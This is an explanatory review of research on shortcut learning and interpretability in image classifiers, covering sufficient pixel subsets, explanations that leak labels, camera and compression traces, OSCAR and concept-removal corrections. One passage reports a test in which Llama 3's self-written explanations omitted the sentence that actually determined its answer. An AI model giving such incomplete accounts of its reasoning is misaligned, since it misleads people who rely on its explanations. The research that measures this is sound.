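| Trained on | Tested on | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full images | Full images | 92.5 | 95.2 | 93.7 |
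| Full images | Selected 5% | 92.5 | 94.8 | 93.3 |
| Full images | Random 5% | 10.0 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| Selected 5% | Selected 5% | 92.5 | 95.0 | 92.6 |
| Random 5% | Random 5% | 50.3 | 51.3 | 53.7 |

The original networks classified the selected pixels almost as accurately as full images, and with slightly more confidence. With random pixels, they were no better than guessing.

Four people correctly classified 19.2% of 100 images reduced in this way, where guessing would give 10%. Their accuracy rose to 40.0% with 30% of the pixels visible and to 68.2% with half of them visible. People classify about 94% of the full images correctly. Even with only four participants, the gap between 19.2% and over 90% is far too large to depend on who took part.

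One possible explanation is that the networks are overconfident. To check this, the team calibrated them, which means rescaling their outputs so that confidence matches accuracy. For ResNet18, the average subset then grew from 2.5% to only 3.5% of the image. For VGG16, it grew from 2.2% to 8.3%, but only 23 test images still reached 99% confidence. Subset size therefore depends on calibration, so comparing sizes between networks can mislead. A network trained to resist adversarial examples also classified nonsensical subsets confidently.

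The other experiments used ImageNet and the Inception v3 network. On average, 9.1% of an image was enough for 90% confidence, but this varied from 1.1% for bearskin hats to 40% for English foxhounds. Many of these pixels lay near the borders and outside the object. In a picture of a pizza, they lay along the plate and the table, and in pictures of traffic lights, they lay in the sky.

A person could recognise a plate or a patch of sky as a background shortcut, so these examples are less strange than the scattered dots in CIFAR-10. The border result needs some caution because it comes from Batched Gradient SIS, which also tended to select edges on CIFAR-10.

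### Smaller subsets for wrong answers

Carter's team also compared images that a network classified correctly with those it misclassified. The misclassified images had smaller sufficient subsets on average, at every confidence threshold and for all three CIFAR-10 networks. This is surprising because the networks were less confident about these images, so one might expect masking to push confidence below the threshold after fewer pixels, leaving larger subsets.

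The researchers conclude that relying on small patterns may cause errors. An auditor could therefore start by reviewing the predictions that rest on very few pixels. But the finding concerns averages, and the normal size of a subset varies greatly between classes. A subset of 2% of the pixels would be ordinary for a bearskin hat but very unusual for a foxhound, so the auditor would have to compare each image's subset size with those of other images in the same class.

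### Why a subset fails on another network

The selected pixels transferred poorly to other networks already trained on full images. On subsets selected using one ResNet18, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 25.8% for another ResNet18, 29.2% for ResNet20 and 27.5% for VGG16. The two ResNet18s differed only in their random starting weights. Yet a new network trained from scratch on such subsets could learn to classify them with about 95% accuracy.

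These results are compatible, because a trained network can only respond to patterns it has learned. Suppose one network has learned to use patterns A and B, and another has learned to use C and D. The second network can use nothing in a picture that shows only A and B, but a new network trained on such pictures can learn to predict the class from them. The team concludes that CIFAR-10 contains many patterns that predict the class, and that a network learns some of them more or less by chance.

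If so, replacing a suspicious network with another trained on the same data could replace one set of meaningless patterns with another. But the accuracies of 26% to 29% are well above guessing, so the networks do share some patterns.

Another possible explanation for the new networks' success is that they learned to infer the selecting network's answer from its choice of pixels. But masked images look unlike anything in the training data, and an auditor has to deal with this simpler problem first.

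### Masked images are unfamiliar to the model

A network trained only on full photographs may behave unpredictably when 95% of a picture is blank. Its confidence could then drop because of the blank pixels themselves rather than the lost information. High confidence is just as hard to interpret, because networks can be very confident about inputs unlike anything in their training data.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be by masking a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures. A network trained on full images classified 0.5% of the masked pictures correctly. New networks trained on masked pictures classified 63.5% correctly, compared with 76.7% for full images. Most of the drop therefore came from the first network's unfamiliarity with masked pictures rather than from lost information.

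Their remedy, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), masks the pixels that a heatmap marks as most important in both the training and test images, then trains new networks from scratch. If the new networks do much worse, the heatmap found pixels that carry information about the class. Carter's team did the reverse and kept the important pixels, but training new networks serves the same purpose. Blank pixels are normal input for a network trained only on sparse images, so its 92% to 95% accuracy shows that the selected pixels do carry information about the class.

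Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that retraining tests a new network, so it shows what a network could learn from the pixels rather than what the original network used. They also tried keeping the important pixels, as Carter's team later did, and found that accuracy hardly varied between heatmap methods. High accuracy in this kind of test is therefore weak evidence that a method chose the right pixels.

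The shape of the visible area matters too. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, trained networks to recognise bird species with 90% of each picture masked. Accuracy was 62% when they masked random scattered pixels, but 5% when they masked a single random rectangle. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so scattered visible pixels preserve much of a picture. They also found that blurring a heatmap improved its ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, although blurring can't add information about the model.

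### The choice of pixels can carry the label

The selection procedure uses the whole image to decide which pixels to keep, so its choice can carry information about the whole image. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme hypothetical case from text, in which an explanation highlights a full stop whenever the model's prediction is positive and a comma whenever it is negative. A second classifier could recover every prediction from the highlighted character, even though punctuation was not the reason for any of them.

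Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turn this into a definition. Let *v* be a set of pixels, **x**_v their values in the image, and E_v a variable that is 1 if the explanation selects exactly these pixels and 0 otherwise. An explanation encodes the label *y* if, for some selections,

P(y | **x**_v, E_v = 1) ≠ P(y | **x**_v)

Knowing that the method chose these pixels gives information about the label that their colours do not. Suppose half of a set of lesions are malignant and every photograph has black corners. A method selects the top left pixel if the lesion is malignant and the top right pixel if it is benign. Seeing that the top left pixel is black leaves the probability of malignancy at 0.5, but knowing that the method selected it raises the probability to 1.

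The pixels that SIS selects could encode the class by their positions alone. There are about 2²⁸⁸ ways to choose 51 of 1,024 pixels, so the choice can carry about 288 bits, and identifying one of ten classes takes less than 4. Because the other pixels are blank, any network trained on the masked images can also detect which ones were kept.

Carter's team selected pixels according to the predicted class rather than the true class, so that the test images' true labels could not leak into the selection. But the networks were right more than 92% of the time, so a prediction gives almost as much information as the label. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that explanations for a predicted class can leak that class and leave out features that support other classes.

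### Do the controls rule this out?

Retraining does not rule out leakage, because a new network can learn from which pixels were selected just as easily as from their colours. The study's results for different pairs of networks suggest that something like this happened. Each row of the table shows the test accuracy, in per cent, of three new networks on pixels selected by one network.

| Pixels selected by | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
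|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (full images) | 92.5 | 95.2 | 93.7 |
| ResNet20 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| ResNet18 | 94.9 | 95.0 | 94.9 |
| VGG16 | 92.1 | 92.6 | 92.6 |

When a network classifies an image from selected pixels alone, its accuracy depends almost entirely on which network selected them. ResNet20 was 2.4 points more accurate with 5% of the pixels than with the full image, as long as the better ResNet18 had selected them.

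Carter and colleagues interpret the success of these pairs as evidence that the selected pixels hold valid signals that don't depend on a particular network design. The new networks may instead have mostly learned to reproduce the selecting network's answers, including its mistakes, which would explain why ResNet20 improved. It is unclear from the figures whether the pixels' positions, their colours or both encoded those answers.

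The random-pixel control has no leakage, because the choice of pixels doesn't depend on the image. It shows that a random 5% of a CIFAR-10 image's pixels is enough for about 50% accuracy. The other 40 points or so could come from better pixels or from the selection itself, and the control can't separate the two.

On ImageNet, where the team kept 10% of the pixels, the control came much closer. These are the results for Inception v3 in per cent. Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the network's five best guesses.

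| Trained and tested on | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full images | 77.2 | 93.5 |
| Selected 10% | 71.4 | 83.7 |
| Random 10% | 64.5 | 85.4 |

Randomly chosen pixels gave most of the accuracy that selected pixels did. A random tenth of such an image is still almost 9,000 pixels, which probably show coarse shapes and colours, so this accuracy does not prove that the patterns are meaningless. With selected pixels, the first guess was right more often than with random ones, but the true class was among the first five guesses less often. This makes sense if the selected pixels mainly reflect the selecting network's first guess and leave out evidence for other classes, but would be odd if they simply contained more information about the image. With a different network, ResNet50, selected pixels did better on both measures, but their lead shrank from 10.0 points for the first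 guess to 1.4 points for the first five.

Other tests could better distinguish between the explanations. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) introduced EVAL-X, which trains an evaluator on randomly masked inputs. The evaluator gets used to sparse images but doesn't learn to infer anything from which pixels were chosen. If it is much less accurate on the pixels an explanation selects than a classifier trained on such selections, the selection probably encodes the label. Carter's team trained networks on random 5% subsets, but reported their accuracy only on other random subsets and on full images. Testing these networks on the selected subsets would be a similar check.

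An auditor could also train a classifier on the positions alone, with every selected pixel painted white. If the classifier failed, the positions would not reveal the class, but success could come from leakage or from pixels that trace the object's outline. Running the selection for a wrong class would also help. If the procedure could find 51 pixels that make a network classify a ship as a frog, a sufficient subset would reveal little about why the network classified the image as a ship.

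### Penalising explanations that encode the label

Puli and colleagues prove that some encoding explanations get the best possible ROAR score. EVAL-X does better, because its best possible score always goes to an explanation that does not encode. But an encoding explanation can still beat an honest one that is less informative. Their own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty:

STRIPE-X = E[log P(y | **x**_v)] − α · E[I(E_v; y | **x**_v)]

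The first term is the EVAL-X score. In the second, I is the mutual information, which measures how much the choice of pixels reveals about the label beyond what their values reveal, and α sets the strength of the penalty. In the example with the black corners, the first term is ln 0.5, or −0.69, and the mutual information is 0.69. With α = 20, the value the team used, the score is −0.69 − 20 × 0.69, or about −14.5. When two classes are equally common, any explanation that does not encode will score at least −0.69, so a lower score is a sign of encoding.

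One test of this used images with four parts: two coloured patches and two photographs, each of a cat or a dog. The colour determined which photograph supplied the label, so an explanation that showed only the relevant photograph left out the role of the colour.

| Explanation | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and relevant photograph | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the same photograph | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
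| Relevant photograph without the colour | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

Higher scores are better in every column. ROAR did not distinguish the misleading explanation in the last row from the best one. EVAL-X ranked the misleading explanation above the uninformative but honest one in the second row. Only STRIPE-X ranked the misleading explanation last.

STRIPE-X would be difficult to apply to sufficient subsets because it has to estimate how likely each selection is. With 2²⁸⁸ possible selections, almost every image has a unique one. The cats-and-dogs test, by comparison, involved only four parts.

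### Questions reduced to a single word

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) found a similar effect in language models before the work on images. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, they repeatedly removed the least important word from a question as long as the model's answer stayed the same. Given a paragraph about Nikola Tesla, one model correctly answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" It gave the same answer when only the word "did" remained, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

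The team tested three tasks: answering questions about a paragraph, answering questions about a picture, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The reduced texts averaged 1.5 to 2.3 words. On the reduced texts, people's scores fell from 81 to 32 for the paragraph questions (measured by overlap with the right answer) and from 76% to 41% for the picture questions. When asked to choose between a reduced text and one with random words removed, people had no clear preference.

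The team shortened only one part of the input, so these models still had the full paragraph, picture or first sentence. A model that ignored the question and picked the most likely answer from the paragraph would also keep its answer when almost every word of the question was removed. That would be a serious fault, but the fault would be using the question too little rather than treating the word "did" as strong evidence.

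Unlike the pixel subsets, many reduced texts worked on other models. When Feng and colleagues gave 150 reduced sentences to a model with a different design, it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time, although only three answers were possible. These patterns therefore seem to come largely from the dataset or how such models learn, and less from one model's random starting weights.

The team attributes this to overconfidence, since ordinary training doesn't teach a model to assign low confidence to nonsense. They trained the models further to give low-confidence predictions on reduced texts while still answering normal ones correctly. Afterwards, the reduced questions about paragraphs averaged 5.0 words instead of 2.3, and people's score on them rose from 32 to 52. The question about Tesla now shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?". Accuracy on normal questions hardly changed. Training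 on randomly shortened texts did not have this effect.

Language models can also write their own explanations, which may omit parts of the input that affected the answer. Puli's team gave Llama 3 short reviews that described a day with one adjective and a film with another. Some reviews ended with an instruction to swap the adjectives. The prompt asked the model to judge the film and list all the words it had used. In more than 70% of cases, Llama 3 listed the adjective that applied to the film but omitted the sentence that determined which adjective applied. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78, far below the limit of −0.69.

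### Ensembling and input dropout

Carter's team tested two ways to reduce overinterpretation. They judged success by the size of the sufficient subsets, because people had recognised images more often when they could see more pixels.

One remedy is ensembling, which averages the outputs of several networks. An ensemble of five ResNet18s reached 96.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.2% for a single network, and its subsets were larger than those of its members. The team suggests that an ensemble is confident only when it finds the patterns that several of its members rely on, which takes more pixels. This should help against patterns that only one network has learned, but it is less likely to help against a shortcut that all the networks share. For example, if all five have learned to predict cancer from a ruler, their average will make the same mistake.

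The other remedy, input dropout, sets a random 20% of the pixels to zero during both training and testing. The table shows percentage accuracy on normal test images and on CIFAR-10-C, which contains the same images with distortions such as noise or blur.

| Network | Normal images | With dropout | Distorted images | With dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5 | 91.0 | 69.4 | 75.5 |
| ResNet18 | 95.2 | 94.2 | 75.1 | 80.4 |
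| VGG16 | 93.7 | 91.1 | 74.1 | 80.4 |

Dropout lowered accuracy by 1 to 3 points on normal images and raised it by 5 to 6 on distorted ones. It also made the sufficient subsets larger. The team thinks that randomly dropping pixels disrupts the small patterns behind overinterpretation. But dropout also trains the network on images with missing pixels, so the subsets may be larger partly because the network handles masked images better, not because it uses better features to classify full ones. The gain on distorted images is better evidence of a practical benefit because it does not depend on masking, although some of those distortions resemble the noise that dropout adds.

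Neither remedy removes a misleading pattern from the data. The researchers recommend both for high-stakes uses but consider better training data more important. In a hospital, that could mean training on photographs from several clinics, so that patterns from one clinic's equipment no longer predict the diagnosis.

The study included one vision transformer, which had 83.9% accuracy on ImageNet. The transformer's sufficient subsets also looked meaningless, but the only evidence is example pictures, with no retraining or human test. *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?* (2022) adopts the SIS criteria for language models that work with code. It is unclear whether anyone has repeated the overinterpretation experiments on vision transformers or language models from 2025 or 2026.

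## Detecting shortcuts that experts cannot see

An expert who reviews concepts can reject a ruler or a watermark after looking at a few images. But some signals are too faint to see, or spread so thinly over the image that no part looks unusual.

Whether people can see a shortcut is a separate question from whether they can name it. A ruler is visible and has a name. The make of a camera is usually invisible in the photograph, but it also has a name, and the image file often records it, so an auditor who suspects the camera can test for it. Other invisible signals have neither a name nor a label. (The nonsensical pixel subsets behind overinterpretation are visible but have no name.)

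Medical images contain at least one strong signal that experts can't see. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays. The networks reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99, even on data from other hospitals, although radiologists widely believe the task is almost impossible. The team could not identify what the networks used. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build gave 0.65.

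Heatmaps also failed to locate all the information that the networks could use to predict race. When the researchers covered the regions that the heatmaps highlighted, the AUC stayed at 0.67 or higher. Removing any one cell of a 3×3 grid made little difference, and in most cases the networks performed almost as well with a single cell as with the whole image. The images clearly contain information about race, but these networks were trained to predict it, so the study does not show that diagnostic networks use it.

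### Traces of cameras and image processing

Ordinary photographs contain traces of how they were taken and processed. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić et al., 2025) looks for these traces in 47 image encoders, including some trained with captions (such as CLIP and SigLIP), some with ImageNet labels, and some on images alone (such as DINOv2).

To test for traces of image processing, the team altered images in small ways and trained a linear probe to recognise the alteration from the encoder's output. With some caption-trained encoders, the probe identified the JPEG compression (one of six settings), sharpening (one of three) and resizing (one of three) with more than 80% accuracy. Guessing would give 17% for JPEG and 33% for the others.

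Cameras are harder to test because people photograph different things with different cameras. The team therefore masked the central 95% of each picture, which stopped the encoders from recognising objects, and used different photographers for training and testing. With every caption-trained encoder, the probe still picked the correct camera manufacturer out of nine more than 20% of the time, and with some encoders more than 30%, compared with 11% for random guessing.

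### How far the traces change predictions

To find out whether these traces affect ordinary tasks, the researchers used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the training images whose representations are most similar to its own. They tested each image with two versions of the training set. In one, only images of the correct class had the same compression as the test image, and in the other, only images of the wrong classes did. If an encoder ignored compression, the accuracy would be the same in both cases.

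*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, measures interference as the difference between the two accuracies. For a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, this difference was 2.7 percentage points for JPEG compression and 4.2 for resizing. The earlier study found the largest effects in caption-trained encoders. Both setups are extreme because they tailor the training set to each test image. When the team assigned the processing at random, accuracy was typically only slightly lower than when every image was processed the same way, so a trace reduces accuracy mainly when it is correlated with the label.

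For cameras, the team took 730 pairs of photographs, each showing the same object or scene once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, the encoder had to find its partner among wrong answers. An encoder could be almost perfect when the wrong answers came from the partner's type of camera, but fall below 85% when they came from the same type as the given photograph. For example, suppose a shared object raises the similarity of two pictures by 0.10 and a shared camera type by 0.12. A picture of a different object taken with the same type of camera then scores higher than the correct answer.

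This is strong evidence that the type of camera affects the result. But most of the phones were several years newer than the cameras, so two current phones might cause less confusion.

### Why encoders learn these traces

Stojnić and colleagues suspected that the traces predict the labels or captions in the training data. They measured the association between JPEG settings and classes with Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Cramér's V was 0.047 in the usual version of ImageNet and 0.067 in a larger version, and encoders trained on the larger version were more sensitive to the traces. The two datasets differ in other ways, so the team also created correlations of known strength.

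In one experiment, each ImageNet class was assigned one of 22 JPEG settings. A chosen share of the images was compressed with the setting of their class, and the rest with a random one. As this share grew, the trained networks encoded compression more strongly and their predictions depended on it more. When class and setting were strongly correlated, accuracy fell on the original test images but rose on test images compressed in the same class-specific way. A test set held out at random from the compressed data would therefore have hidden the problem.

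In another experiment, the team trained networks on three sets of 6.4 million captioned images, in which the correlation between camera settings and caption topics (Cramér's V) was 0.166, 0.255 or 0.396. The strongest correlation led to the most interference with predictions, but probe accuracy showed no clear pattern. An auditor who only ran probes could have missed the difference.

Networks trained with the JPEG correlation also became more sensitive to resizing, camera manufacturer and aperture. They seem to learn to use fine pixel patterns in general, so testing for sensitivity to one trace may also give some indication of sensitivity to others. Corrections for one trace also carried over to others. The table shows results for a ResNet50 trained on ordinary ImageNet, with accuracies in per cent and interference in percentage points. The correction layer is a linear layer added after training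 to make the JPEG setting unrecognisable.

| Correction | JPEG setting identified | Manufacturer identified | JPEG interference | Camera interference | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 | 23.8 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 78.2 |
| Extra augmentation in training | 30.7 | 21.4 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 77.3 |
| Correction layer | 31.2 | 19.4 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 77.2 |
| Both | 24.7 | 18.9 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 76.5 |

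Accuracy falls only slightly here. It could fall more for skin lesions, because the most effective augmentations include blurring and colour changes, and a lesion's colour and fine structure are legitimate evidence.

### Comparing heatmaps with OSCAR

An auditor can't easily change a patient's sex in a brain scan to test whether a model relies on it, as they could recompress a photograph to test for reliance on compression. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) proposes OSCAR for such cases. OSCAR tests for reliance on a sensitive attribute, meaning a personal characteristic such as sex or race. It assumes that if a diagnostic model relies on sex, the image regions that influence its predictions should resemble those that influence a model trained to predict sex. The method extends the group's earlier work on Alzheimer's disease in *Invisible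 Attributes, Visible Biases* (2025).

1. Train two models besides the one under audit: a baseline for the same diagnosis, using data in which the disease is about equally common in both sexes, and a model that predicts sex.
2. Compute a heatmap for every held-out image with each of the three models.
3. Divide all images into the same regions, average the relevance within each region, and rank the regions of each image.
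4. For each model, take the median rank of each region over all images. This gives one rank profile per model.
5. Calculate the correlation between the profiles of the audited model and the sex model, controlling for the baseline.
6. Map the regions that contribute most to this correlation.

The regions can be squares of a grid, areas that follow the edges in the images, or parts of an anatomical atlas. Step 5 is necessary because all three models may favour the same regions, such as the middle of the picture. If *r* is the ordinary correlation between two profiles, and T, S and B stand for the audited model, the sex model and the baseline, the partial correlation is

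ρ = (r_TS − r_TB r_SB) / √((1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_SB²))

Suppose r_TB is 0.6 and r_SB is 0.5. If r_TS is 0.3, the baseline explains all of it and ρ is zero. If r_TS is 0.7, ρ is 0.4/0.69, or 0.58.

The team trained the audited models on heavily skewed data. Of 10,000 face photographs, only 25 showed blond men and only 25 showed women who were not blond. The chest X-rays were equally skewed, and the Alzheimer's data included only two women with the disease and four healthy men. The table shows the partial correlations and gives a range where the team tried several ways of dividing the images.

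| Task and attribute | ResNet50 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Blond hair, gender | 0.96–0.97 | 0.85–0.86 |
| Fluid around the lungs, sex | 0.90–0.92 | 0.76–0.80 |
| Alzheimer's disease, sex | 0.89 | not tested |

Hair colour and gender coincided in 99.5% of the training photographs, so the "hair colour" model was almost a gender model and a high correlation was expected. As a more demanding control, Achara and colleagues added counterexamples in steps until they made up 40% of the training data. The partial correlation fell towards zero for the X-rays and became negative for the faces. They think the results differ because gender is visible in particular parts of a face, while signs of sex are spread over a chest X-ray.

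Linear probes showed this change much less clearly. Gender was almost as easy to read from the balanced baseline (AUC 0.972) as from the ResNet50 trained on skewed faces (0.982). Removing the direction that a probe had found for the attribute also barely changed the predictions, so this test could have wrongly suggested that the model wasn't using a shortcut.

### What a high correlation shows

A high partial correlation means that the audited model ranks regions like the sex model, beyond what the baseline explains. This supports the suspicion of a shortcut but does not prove it, because two models can use different features in the same region. The partial correlation also doesn't measure how strongly the audited model relies on the shortcut. If the audited model's profile has a correlation of 0.95 with the baseline's, only about 10% of its variance remains after controlling for the baseline,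 and even a partial correlation of 0.9 describes only that remainder. The baseline may also use the attribute, in which case controlling for the baseline hides some of the audited model's reliance.

The significance test also needs caution, because its p-values may be too small. It shuffles the regions 10,000 times and checks how often a correlation this high arises by chance. But ResNet50's heatmaps start as a 7×7 grid, and the finer divisions contain hundreds of regions interpolated from those 49 values, so neighbouring regions are not independent. The team also resampled the test images, which avoids this problem but measures only the uncertainty from the choice of images.

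OSCAR also depends on its heatmaps. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks on pictures of cats and dogs in which a watermark either predicted the class, appeared at random or was absent. With five common attribution methods, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variance in the relevance assigned to that area, while whether the watermark had predicted the class in training explained at most 3%. OSCAR should cancel some of this effect because its three models process the same images. Its main experiments also use Grad-CAM, which Clark's team did not test. Still, the effects of sharp edges on the heatmaps could easily hide a faint shortcut signal.

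The researchers tested OSCAR more directly by changing the model. They reduced the influence of the regions that OSCAR linked to gender and increased the influence of those it linked to hair colour. On the faces, ResNet50's accuracy for the worst-classified group rose from 20.8% to 74.8%, compared with an average of 21.1% when the maps were shuffled. On the X-rays, accuracy for the worst-classified group rose only from 25.9% to 30.3% for ResNet50 and fell slightly for InceptionV3. The results are good evidence that OSCAR finds regions the model depends on in faces, but weak evidence that it does so in X-rays.

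A map can correctly show which regions a network uses without showing whether the signal there comes from anatomy or from the scanner. *Understanding Sources of Demographic Predictability in Brain MRI* (Avci, Achara et al., 2026) separates brain scans into anatomy and contrast, which depends on the scanner and its settings. Networks predicted sex with a balanced accuracy of 96% from either the original scans or anatomy alone, and 78% from contrast alone. At other sites, accuracy from contrast often fell to chance. Standardising the scanners would therefore leave most of the information about sex in place, and removing the anatomical differences could also remove signs of Alzheimer's disease.

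### What the tests require

| | Camera-trace tests | OSCAR |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected attribute | Required | Required |
| Labels | From known alterations or image files | For the training and test images |
| Additional models | A linear probe to test encoding | A balanced baseline and an attribute model |
| Controlled changes | Altered images or matched photographs | None |
| Alignment of images | Not required | Approximate alignment |

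The camera-trace tests are better suited to attributes that an auditor can alter. Their interference measure directly tests whether a trace changes the output, and they work for traces that cover the whole image. OSCAR can be used for attributes that an auditor can't alter, but it compares image regions, so a colour cast or compression that affects every region equally might not produce a distinctive ranking.

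### When nobody suspects the attribute

Neither approach can search for an attribute that nobody has thought of. An auditor can still check whether the data contain an unknown signal by training a new network on images with the relevant content removed, as Bissoto and colleagues did by covering the lesions. A camera trace would remain after the lesion is covered because it extends over the whole photograph. The auditor could also filter the images to keep only fine detail, since Gichoya's team found that networks could still predict race after filtering had made the anatomy unrecognisable.

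If the new network still predicts the diagnosis, the remaining pixels contain an informative signal, but it could be legitimate, such as sun damage around a lesion. The test also can't identify the signal or show that the original model uses it. ICON's unexplained share has a similar limitation. A covering test also misses any signal confined to the lesion.

Data from another clinic can expose an unknown shortcut if the correlation is different there. But suppose every clinic photographs worrying lesions with its newer camera and none records which camera it used. The model's accuracy would stay high at every clinic, and an expert would see nothing wrong in the photographs. A covering test might show that the background predicts the diagnosis, but without those records, the auditor couldn't directly trace this to the cameras.

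## Confirming a suspected shortcut and correcting the model

Many methods for finding shortcuts end with a person looking at heatmaps, concepts or decoded images and deciding whether something is wrong. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tests whether this works when the person hasn't been told what to look for.

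### Do people notice shortcuts in explanations?

The team trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. To give some networks a shortcut, they added a signal (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They then tested the networks by adding the signal to images assigned to other classes and counting how many switched to the altered class. A network counted as relying on the signal if more than 85% switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every signal.

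The researchers then compared each heatmap with an ideal one that highlighted only the signal, using a similarity score that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. On bone-age X-rays, four heatmap methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 with the tag but only 0.13 to 0.21 with the blur. The heatmaps also highlighted the tag in normal networks, with scores of 0.46 to 0.61, so a highlighted tag was weak evidence that the network used it.

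TCAV, which measures a model's sensitivity to a chosen concept, detected the tag and the stripes when the team tested for them, but not the blur. When the team tested only clinical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores did not reveal which networks had a shortcut. They also tried ACE, which finds concepts without a predefined list by cutting images into segments and grouping similar ones. Its segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the tested images and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

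In the user study, 200 participants rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told only one of the two groups about the possible shortcuts. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, uninformed | Normal model, informed | Shortcut model, uninformed | Shortcut model, informed |
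|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only informed participants who saw TCAV scores rejected the shortcut model. Uninformed participants who saw heatmaps or TCAV scores were slightly more cautious about the shortcut model than about the normal one, but their median rating of 3 was not low enough to count as a rejection. One-point differences also may not be meaningful, since informed participants who saw no explanation preferred the shortcut model.

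The study therefore supports using explanations to confirm a suspected shortcut more than to discover an unsuspected one. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, however, that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare types of explanation on this task. The participants in Adebayo's study were not medical experts. The study also did not cover newer displays such as CRP's concept heatmaps, and the participants in CRP's own user study knew which artefact to look for.

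Discovery sometimes works. In a study of correction methods, Delzer and Bender sorted heatmaps with SpRAy and found two correlations they had not planned. Some tissue images had a black bar across them, and the background colour of some portraits seemed to be related to the person's hair colour. But these correlations also made it harder to label the shortcuts they were looking for.

### Four ways to test a suspicion

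The simplest test is to **add or remove the feature** in the input. In the invented hospital, an auditor could paste a ruler into photographs that have none and erase it from photographs that have one. If the malignancy score changes, the network uses the ruler in its prediction rather than only encoding it, and the heatmap method's bias toward sharp edges can't fully explain the heatmap.

Any unfamiliar object could disrupt the network, so the auditor should also paste in another object of similar size, such as a strip of card, and erase a patch of bare skin with the same method used to erase the rulers. If the ruler is a shortcut, adding it should raise the score, erasing it should lower the score, and these control edits should have less effect.

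The next test is to **compare real images with and without the feature**, separately for each class. This rules out the possibility that the effect came only from the editing. Suppose the hospital tests its network on 1,000 new photographs with the same mix of rulers and diagnoses as before:

| | With ruler | Without ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant | 152 of 160 correct (95%) | 12 of 40 correct (30%) |
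| Benign | 32 of 80 correct (40%) | 702 of 720 correct (97.5%) |

The network misses 70% of the melanomas that have no ruler, but these are so few that they barely affect its average accuracy. It classifies 898 images correctly, an accuracy of 89.8%. Accuracy also looks acceptable within each class, at 82% for malignant lesions and almost 92% for benign ones.

The table alone doesn't prove that the ruler causes these errors. The melanomas without a ruler did not worry the dermatologists, so they may simply be harder to recognise. The auditor should therefore compare photographs with and without a ruler, ideally of the same lesion, or otherwise of lesions similar in size and appearance.

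An auditor can also **test the model on data where the correlation is broken**, to measure how much accuracy the model loses without it. The hospital's own photographs are a better starting point than another clinic's, which may differ in many other ways. The smallest group in the table has 40 images, so the auditor could draw 40 from each group. Ruler and diagnosis would then be unrelated, and the expected accuracy would be the average of the four percentages, 65.6%. Retraining on balanced data, as Rane's team did with sex and binge drinking, instead shows how well a new network can do without the shortcut.

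Finally, the auditor can **remove the concept inside the model**. This helps because a pasted ruler might also change the prediction by altering the picture's brightness or covering part of the lesion. If pasting in a ruler no longer has an effect after the auditor removes the ruler's direction from the activations, but still does after they remove a random direction, the effect probably comes from the ruler's representation. If the effect remains after removing the ruler's direction, the result is less informative, because a network can represent a ruler along several directions.

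### Removing a concept direction

The same operation can correct a model permanently. Anders and colleagues introduced this method, projective class artifact compensation (P-ClArC), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019). They used an extended version of SpRAy to find artefacts and then suppressed the model's representation of them.

It starts with a concept activation vector **v** of length 1, fitted to images with and without the artefact. These should all come from one class, since otherwise **v** may also capture the difference between the classes. A new layer then changes every activation vector **a** to

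**a**′ = **a** − (**v**ᵀ**a** − **v**ᵀ**z**)**v**

where **z** is the average activation of images without the artefact. After this step, every image has the same strength along **v**, so the later layers can no longer use that direction to tell images apart. A variant, A-ClArC, sets **z** to the average of the images that have the artefact. It then needs further training, because the original model would otherwise tend to assign every image to the class associated with the artefact.

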